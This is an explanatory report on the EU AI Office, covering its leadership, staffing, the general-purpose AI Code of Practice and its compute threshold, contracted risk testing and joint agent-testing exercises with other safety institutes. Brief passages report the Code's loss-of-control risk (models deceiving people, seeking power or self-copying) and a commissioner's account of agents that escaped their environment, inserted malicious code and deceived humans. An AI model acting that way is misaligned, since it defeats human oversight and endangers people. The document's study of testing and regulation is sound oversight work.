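# The EU AI Office: its leaders and its work as the EU's AI safety institute

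## The AI Office and the people who run it

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It also promotes the development and use of AI in Europe and represents the EU in an international network of government bodies that test advanced AI. The Commission created the Office by a decision in January 2024. The Office opened that June and had about 145 staff by the summer of 2026.

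The rules come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, banning a few and setting conditions for others that could endanger safety or fundamental rights. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because those models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the models' capabilities. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports the Commission's examples, among them nuclear and biological incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the loss of human control over a model.

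An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches how to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. In the EU, the AI Office does this work instead of a separate institute. Unlike most such bodies, it also regulates the companies whose models it tests.

### A directorate, not an agency

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, rather than an independent agency like the EU's medicines regulator. Kroet, in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, described it in May 2024 as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit. The Office has no legal personality of its own and depends on the Commission for its posts and money. The AI Act also gives its enforcement powers to the Commission. The Office's staff can build a case against a provider, but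 the Commission decides on any fine.

The Office opened with five units and now has six. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists them: excellence in AI and robotics, regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. The Office also has two advisers outside the units, one for science and one for international affairs. Two of the units are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act. The regulation and compliance unit (A.2 in the Commission's numbering) handles the legal side, and the AI safety unit (A.3) assesses and tests the most capable models.

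Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for tech sovereignty, has had political responsibility for the AI Office since December 2024. She was still defending the AI Act in that role in the autumn of 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Roberto Viola, who works under her, has been director-general of DG CONNECT since 2015. He was previously the department's deputy head and, before that, secretary general of AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator (European Commission, 2025, *Roberto Viola*). He was still director-general on 1 October 2026, according to a news-agency item published that day (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, 2026, *Tlc*).

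Lucilla Sioli has directed the Office since it opened. Matthieu Delescluse heads the AI safety unit under her. Kilian Gross, who had developed and coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT, took charge of the regulation unit in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

As of December 2026, the senior posts in this line-up are more certain than the lower ones. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in December 2025 that a recent departure would lead to further changes in the leadership. Sioli seems to have stayed, since a version of Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* updated for 2026 names her as director, but this is weak evidence. It is less certain whether Gross still runs the regulation unit.

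### Sioli's case for doing both jobs

Sioli is an economist with doctorates from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan. She is a career official who joined the Commission in 1997 and was its director for AI and digital industry before she took over the Office. In August 2025 she explained the Office's purpose at length to CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published her account as *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025).

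Sioli began her account of the Office with research, funding and computing power, rather than the regulation that outsiders tend to associate with it. She said that at least three or four of its six units work on innovation. She argued for keeping innovation and regulation in the same office because Europe's economy will benefit from AI only if businesses and citizens use it, and they will use it only if they trust it, which is what the AI Act is meant to achieve. She therefore regards innovation policy and trust policy as "two sides of the same coin". She said that there is no trade-off between innovation and regulation, and that Europe lags in AI mainly because its markets are still split among 27 member states. She also said that the Act leaves about 90 percent of the AI market unregulated.

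Sioli argued that the Act does not scare investors away, citing the Commission's plan for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. When the Commission asked who might want to invest in one, it received more than 76 expressions of interest. But public money would pay for part of each gigafactory, so the replies reflect interest in subsidised computing power at least as much as comfort with the rules.

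In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, published a little over 100 days after the Office opened, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the think tank Centre for Future Generations questioned whether one organisation should handle innovation, safety and regulation when many of those aims conflict. They suggested that if the Office could not recruit outside scientists, it might have to keep to regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research body, a "CERN for AI".

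The disagreement is over what happens when the two aims conflict. Mistral, the French developer, is the kind of company that a European innovation policy exists to help, and the Office also supervises it as a provider. If trust drives adoption, strict supervision is good for Mistral too. If supervision mostly takes up time and money, Sioli has to decide which half of her directorate to favour, and Viola and Virkkunen, above her, face the same choice.

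### Two posts that stayed empty

The AI Office was slow to hire senior staff. When it opened, it had no head of its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. A source inside the EU institutions told Agence Europe that they expected names by the summer of 2024, but the Office took a year and a half to fill the first post and about two years to fill the second.

The head of the safety unit manages the people who evaluate and test general-purpose models, especially those with systemic risk. According to Table.Media (2024), the news service Contexte reported in June 2024 that Dragoș Tudorache would get the job. Tudorache was one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and he pushed hard for a European AI agency or office during the negotiations. He never took up the post. In December 2025 Bertuzzi reported that it would go to Delescluse, who has two decades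 of experience in digital policy. That background suggests he is a policy specialist rather than an AI researcher.

Unlike a head of unit, who runs a team, the lead scientific adviser is responsible for the quality of the science across the whole Office. According to the job advertisement quoted in Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, the adviser would ensure "scientific rigor and integrity" and concentrate on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, working closely with the safety unit.

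The Commission first looked for this adviser among its own staff, and Petropoulos and Reddel criticised that internal search. They thought it very unlikely that an EU institution already employed a scientist of the right calibre, since such a person could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company. They also argued that a weak appointment would hurt later hiring, because the adviser would influence whom the Office hired and good researchers want to work for someone they respect. They compared the Office with the British and American institutes. In under three months, they wrote, the British institute had recruited staff with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, and the American one had quickly hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety.

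The Commission opened the search to outsiders in November or December 2024. By May 2025 it had received dozens of applications but had not appointed an adviser. It had also said that it would prefer a candidate from a European country. Kroet connects this preference with the Commission's 2023 choice of Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, a post with a say in cases against American technology companies. She withdrew after a political backlash in which President Emmanuel Macron of France criticised the choice of a non-European. EU rules allow the institutions to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, so the obstacle was more political than legal.

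The Commission had some reason to be cautious. The adviser's judgment of a model could lead to a fine for the company that made it, and the recruits Petropoulos and Reddel cited as examples had come from DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies the Office now supervises. The British institute could hire such people with less worry because it has no power to fine anyone. But a preference for Europeans shrinks an already small pool of candidates, and it doesn't explain why the search took so long.

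The vacancies mattered because the Office had neither a permanent head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser while independent experts wrote the Code of Practice and when the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Code is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

Alessandro Abate, Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford, finally arrived as Lead Scientific Advisor in the summer of 2026. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* gives his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems, whose behaviour depends partly on chance. Verification means showing mathematically that a system will stay within set limits, or how likely it is to do so. Abate has applied this to autonomous systems and to AI. The critics got an outside scientist,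 though he comes from a university and not from one of the leading AI companies. His subject bears directly on how much a test can prove about a model, which is arguably what a testing body most needs to know.

### The Scientific Panel

Abate works inside the Office, but the Commission also appointed 60 outside experts to a Scientific Panel in June 2026. The panel advises the Office and the national authorities on general-purpose AI. The AI Act requires its members to be independent of AI providers, which addresses concerns about conflicts of interest in a way that hiring from those companies would not.

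Besides giving opinions, the Panel can under the Act send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. It may also appoint Panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. This could be a real help to an Office with a few dozen technical staff, but an alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the Panel's sixty scientists have other jobs, so they cannot replace a permanent testing team.

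### Counting the staff

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to have 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. A year later the Office had 100 and hoped to reach 140 by the end of 2025, but it didn't reach that number until 2026. The most detailed count is from July 2026, when a Commission official put the total at 145, with 38 in the AI safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). These two enforcement units together had about half of the Office's staff.

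Other sources give slightly different figures for the safety unit's staff. Earlier in 2026, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen answered that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in late July, two days before Soares published the figure of 38. In September, the *New York Times* reported about 40, according to Uuk's summary of the article.

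Some of the gap is rounding, and the number of staff changes as people join and leave. Virkkunen may also have counted seconded experts or recruits who had not yet started, though nobody has said so. The gap is too small to change anyone's view of the unit.

The figures differ more on how many people work on enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for firm use of the new powers, told Soares that only about 35 people do. That is the size of one of the two units and less than half of their combined staff. Which number is fairer depends on whether "enforcement" means everyone who applies the AI Act or only those who deal with the providers of general-purpose models, since the regulation unit also handles the rest of the Act.

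The number 38 also appears in press reports about extra staff, but the reports conflict. McNeil, writing for the Associated Press on 31 July 2026, described 38 additional people as a new team that the EU was already adding to the Office. Soares had written a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed 38 extra employees, and that the posts depended on the EU budget for 2027. The Commission's call for applications, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), supports Soares. In it, the Commission sets a deadline of 8 September, estimates about 40 openings over 2027, mainly in the safety and regulation units, and reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. These openings appear to be the same posts as the 38.

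As of December 2026, the extra staff have not started work. Votemap's *Final vote on the EU budget for 2027* records that Parliament adopted the budget on 25 November by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions, but it is unclear whether the budget funds all 38 posts. The European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) highlights the increases that Parliament won in the negotiations, and none of them is for the AI Office. However, the Commission had already asked for these posts, so they would not appear among Parliament's additions anyway. If the budget funds all 38, the two enforcement units will grow by about half.

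The Commission and AI companies both want to hire specialists in model evaluation, interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), cybersecurity and biological risk. The Commission offers them a one-year contract, which it can extend to six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass the EU's selection test for contract staff.

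## Defining systemic risk: the Code of Practice and its authors

Before the AI Office can hold a provider to the AI Act's stricter duties, its specialists need to know whether the provider's model poses systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that companies build on one model.

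Providers cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will match the best ones, so the Act adds a threshold they can check. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

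### What the compute threshold catches and misses

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model.

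A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, just above it. Users might struggle to tell these two models apart, but the Act presumes systemic risk only for the second. The smaller model would also reach the threshold if its provider trained it on about 16.7 trillion tokens.

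Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet V3 rivalled some of the leading American models of the time. A model can also become more capable after training if it gets better tools or more computing power to work through each problem. The Commission can designate capable models that fall below the threshold, but only after someone has identified them.

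The threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter raised this in a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces above the text. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They wrote that the threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute and give providers a fast way to contest the presumption.

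The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states block it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief the member states on its plans in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

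A higher threshold would fit the Act's definition better and would let a small safety unit focus on fewer companies. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a rival releases a better one. Because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, it is hard to keep such a model in the systemic-risk class, wherever the threshold is set.

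### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Act contains little detail on how a provider should assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the Code of Practice is meant to supply it. The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, ran the drafting meetings and documented the results. These experts read the submissions and wrote the text. Sioli told CSIS in August 2025 that the Code was not a Commission document, although the Commission and the member states had endorsed it.

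The work began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people took part, from AI companies, industry groups, universities and civil society, and the Office had already received almost 430 submissions in a public consultation. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the experts who led the four working groups:

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
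|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

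That makes 13 people, the same number the Commission gave when it published the Code. Sioli said 17 in her CSIS interview but didn't explain the figure. Thirteen is safer to use because each person is named.

The nine members of groups 2 to 4 wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) and are all listed on its title page. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is the best known. Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament, Samwald works on AI at the Medical University of Vienna, and Ziosi studies standards for advanced AI at Oxford. Rajkumar co-founded the British AI safety institute and Zacherl helped build its technical team, so the Office could draw on some of that institute's experience while its own senior posts were vacant.

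The participants commented on successive drafts, in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. This is a reasonable ground for consulting them closely, but the workshops also gave them an extra chance to argue for lighter rules.

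The Code was due by May 2025. The chairs released a third draft in March, but the Commission didn't publish the final version until 10 July, which left companies three weeks before the obligations began to apply on 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

A company that follows the Code can still be challenged, despite the endorsement. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition, includes the Code's warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the Act, only harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),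 a briefing that its researchers updated that month.

### From finding a risk to reporting it

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk across all its models. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It then runs lighter tests throughout a model's development and a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

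The full assessment starts with a list of risks. Every company's list includes the same four, and each company has to look for others itself. For each risk, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen. A cyber offence scenario, for instance, might describe a criminal group that uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and attack many hospitals at once.

To analyse each risk, the company then tests the model, reviews research and past incidents, and traces how the model could contribute to the harm. From this it estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", so two companies' results may be hard to compare. After release, the company keeps gathering evidence and gives independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already been through the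 process.

Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. One tier might cover models that help beginners exploit known software flaws, and a higher tier might cover models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The company must leave a safety margin, since tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections, and repeat the assessment.

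The company makes this decision by its own criteria, which the Code requires it to justify. The Code sets no common limit on acceptable risk, so a cautious developer and a careless one could both follow every step and reach different answers about very similar models. The AI Office then has to judge whether the reasons are good enough, which is harder than checking that the documents exist.

The Code calls for two kinds of protection. Safety mitigations affect what users can do with the model. A company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests or limit access to vetted users. Security mitigations protect the model from theft. They must at least withstand insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable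 one is already free to download.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the day it puts the model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples could help the Office's staff check whether the company has interpreted its scores correctly. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

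Other commitments cover serious incidents, record-keeping and responsibility inside the company. The rules on responsibility separate the executives who build and sell models from those who monitor the risk. They also add a board-level body to oversee both groups and auditors to check the system. These rules were apparently not clear enough, since the European Commission published a separate interpretation in October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a detailed checklist for companies.

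### The four named risks and the others

Every company that signs the chapter has to assess these four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** A model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or could make an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code mentions models that deceive people, seek power, copy themselves or build other AI systems on their own.
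- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including by automating the search for software flaws.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For other risks, the company draws on a list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment or to democratic processes, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. A risk on this list counts as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires, among other things, that it be specific to high-impact capabilities. This condition could exclude even large-scale discrimination. A biased model could treat millions of job applicants unfairly, but much older and weaker models can do the same, so a company could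 argue that the risk does not come from advanced capabilities.

The Commission's August 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes the scope more broadly, listing threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks. This suggests the Office might question a company that dismissed such threats too quickly, though the announcement doesn't change the Code.

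### What the chairs and the officials have said

The nine people who wrote the safety chapter published their statement on 10 July 2025, the same day as the Code. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but most of the statement listed what the Commission still had to do. Besides a new threshold, they wanted regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted a safety unit of 100 people and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

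They also worried that the Office was not watching the technology closely enough. Its staff were exceptional but few, they wrote, and had so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development. They proposed a foresight unit to do this.

The Commission has since acted on some of these requests. It had a whistleblower tool in place when enforcement began in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, so the office now follows frontier AI at least some of the time. The safety unit is still less than half the size the chairs wanted.

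Sioli has described the Code mainly as a practical tool, telling CSIS that it was "like a checklist" that let her staff see whether a company was meeting its obligations. The comparison fits requirements such as sending a report on time or appointing someone to oversee risk. It works less well for the central question of whether a risk is acceptable, because the Code relies on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", which somebody has to interpret for each model.

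Virkkunen has spoken more directly about the dangers. According to Uuk, she told a conference in autumn 2026 about AI agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived humans that summer. These are examples of what the Code calls loss of control and cyber offence. The Commission's announcement in August introduced Abate as the Office's scientific adviser but quoted neither him nor Delescluse, the two officials closest to the technical judgments.

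### Who signed, and who objected

On 1 August 2025 the European Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025). In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission later listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. It does not explain why this is fewer than 26. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, is on the list.

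Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. It objected to the rest of the Code, especially the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the Code and had still not signed in July 2026, according to Soares.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about the detail, because the Act requires providers to test their models and reduce systemic risks but does not prescribe a safety margin or five random samples from each test. The Code's defenders can answer that it is voluntary and that a company with a better method is free to use it. Sioli similarly said that companies that do not sign must still comply with the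 Act, and that her staff will ask them more questions to find out how they do so. The Code being voluntary answers the complaint about going beyond the law better than the complaint about uncertainty, because a company that does not sign has even less idea of what the Office will accept.

Smaller European developers worried instead that rules written for the largest companies would also apply to them. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to report in less detail and use simpler management structures. A higher threshold would help them more, since many would then have no systemic-risk duties.

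When the third draft of the Code appeared in March 2025, civil society organisations and several of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act objected that it made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. The final version partly addresses this by requiring companies to consider such risks when they draw up their lists. But each company still decides whether a risk to rights is systemic, and if it decides that a risk is not, the Code does not require it to define tiers for that risk or reduce it.

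The chairs' best defence is that they could not change the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks that the most advanced models make possible. Other EU laws deal with discrimination and privacy, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. But the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the rights groups have a stronger case than when the chairs finished the Code.

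## Testing models and working with other countries' safety institutes

Under the Code of Practice, companies test their own models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To check those decisions, the AI Office must be able to test models itself, or at least recognise a bad test. An AI safety institute normally does this work, and also advises its government and cooperates with its counterparts abroad.

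Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, compared the AI Office with the British institute, which had just changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI). By March 2025, AISI had evaluated 16 models and published a collection of benchmark tests for others to use. It had also tested a model with its American counterpart before the model's release. The AI Office had not evaluated any models. It has done more since then, but AISI is still well ahead on testing:

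| Function | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Tests models | 16 by March 2025, and more since | Two unnamed open models in a joint exercise in 2025 |
| Develops test methods | Publishes its own tools and research | Mainly pays contractors to develop tests |
| Advises government | Gives ministers evidence about AI safety | Belongs to the EU's executive and helps to write its rules |
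| Works with counterparts | Coordinates the Network | Has been a member of the Network since it began |
| Investigates companies | No | Yes |

### A tester that is also a regulator

Combining testing and regulation means that when the AI Office finds a dangerous capability, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk or restrict the model. AISI can warn the company, ministers and the public, but it cannot compel the company to act. Testing should also make the Office a better regulator, because people who have run evaluations are harder to mislead with a flattering test report.

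The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies would be more candid with the testers. AISI gets access to models by agreement, and a company risks little by showing it an unfinished model. The same company has reason to be careful with the AI Office, because anything the staff find could become evidence against the company. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October 2026. These are two of the companies whose new models a testing body most needs to see.

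Being a regulator could also make it harder for the Office to learn from other institutes. AISI holds confidential information from companies, and Thurnherr and colleagues advised it and the Office to work separately on evaluations that depend on such information.

The argument for combining the roles is strongest for models already on the market, because the Office has a legal right to access them. It is weaker for models still in development, when testers depend more on the company's goodwill and an early warning would be most useful.

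Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that AISI should lead on new test methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the Office should standardise evaluations, fit them into regulation and support independent evaluators. They thought the Office could make good use of AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The Office has since commissioned its own CBRN tests.

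### Contractors and outside evaluators

The AI safety unit is small, so the Office contracts out much of its technical work. Its main tender, for "technical assistance for AI safety", is worth €9.08 million. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes the tender's six lots, five of which cover one type of risk each. The values of the first four lots come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post that urged AI safety groups to bid.

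| Lot | Value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor, lead unclear |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €2.28 million, together with lot 6 | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6. Software for running tests | See lot 5 | Unclear |

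The first four lots match the Code's four named risks. The fifth concerns risks from how people and institutions use a model. The Office is therefore paying for research on harms that the Code lets companies set aside more easily.

FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches AI safety. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026), its three-year job is to model how an attack might happen, build tests for those scenarios and use them to assess leading models. It will also brief the Commission regularly on new developments. SecureBio (2026), which is developing the biological tests, had already won a similar contract from the US government. Since SaferAI wants firm enforcement of the Act, a company that did badly on the consortium's tests might question whether the tests were neutral.

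Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, had already helped the Office prepare the Code. Its partners on the fifth lot include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Together they will design tests and a compliance toolkit, and carry out evaluations at the Office's request. Their work began in January 2026, seven months before the Office gained its enforcement powers in August, and runs to the end of 2028.

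In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Keeping tests private helps because the questions in a public test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. But outside scientists cannot check a private test for mistakes, and a provider may not accept a finding that it cannot reproduce.

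The tender works out at about €3 million a year. Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million, but that also paid for staff and computing power, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the difference in scale.

The Office has also tried to bring independent testers together. In April 2025 it held a workshop in Brussels on how to evaluate systemic risk. Irregular (2025), a security company whose chief executive spoke there, counted more than 50 organisations at the event. In *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, a talk at a machine-learning conference that July, Sioli listed a "Network of Evaluators" among the Office's initiatives. It is unclear how many members the network has or whether they have tested anything for the Office.

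As of December 2026, the Office does not appear to have published an evaluation of any named model. Its only detailed public results seem to come from a joint exercise with other safety institutes in July 2025.

### The Network and its joint exercises

The Network carried out that exercise. Ten members founded it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office holds the EU's seat. France belongs to the EU but also has its own seat through its national evaluation institute, INESIA.

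The founding meeting covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. The Office had its largest role in risk assessment, where it coordinated a joint statement with the UK even though it had no head of AI safety at the time. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) summarises the statement in six principles. A risk assessment should produce results that people can act on, be transparent, cover a wide range of risks, involve many kinds of stakeholder, continue over time and be reproducible. Few people would object to these principles, but they are hard to carry out.

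Members presented a first joint test in San Francisco and held a second, on how models perform in different languages, in Paris in February 2025. They published the third when they met in Vancouver in July. Sioli told CSIS a month later that the members have "very different profiles" and tasks but share an interest in advancing the science of evaluation. Joint exercises make sense for them, since a regulator and a research institute both need to know whether a test works.

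The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led one half, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that on tasks involving sensitive information, one model did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian analysts suspected that the model was just worse at carrying out the harmful instructions in Farsi, rather than safer. The EU has 24 official languages, so the AI Office could easily mistake a model's incompetence in one of them for safety.

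### How the test settings changed the results

The UK led the other half of the exercise, on cybersecurity. AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the tests on two openly released models, identified in the report only as E and F. Each test was a hacking puzzle in which the agent had to find a hidden piece of text on a computer system. The Cybench set has 40 professional-level puzzles, and the InterCode set has 79 that proved much easier.

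Each agent could run system commands and Python programs, and normally had ten attempts at every puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see how much the score changed. In one set of runs with the ordinary instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for Model F. The exercise is useful for what it shows about testing, but its scores are no guide to what models can do in late 2026.

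**Temperature** controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more different commands on InterCode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F's score barely changed, probably because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. The report's list of key findings mixes up the two models, but its detailed results show that it was Model E's score that fell.

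**Token budget.** Doubling the token budget to 5 million made almost no difference on Cybench, even though Model E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Both models stopped making much progress before they had used 1 million tokens. Model E often repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, while Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget, so a low limit could hide what they can do.

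**Tools and instructions.** Taking away one tool or telling the agent to reason step by step had no significant effect on success. Without the Python tool, both agents ran Python through the command line, which used far more tokens.

Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so a tester who tried each puzzle only once could have got a noticeably different score. Five attempts at each puzzle removed most of the uncertainty, and another five made little difference.

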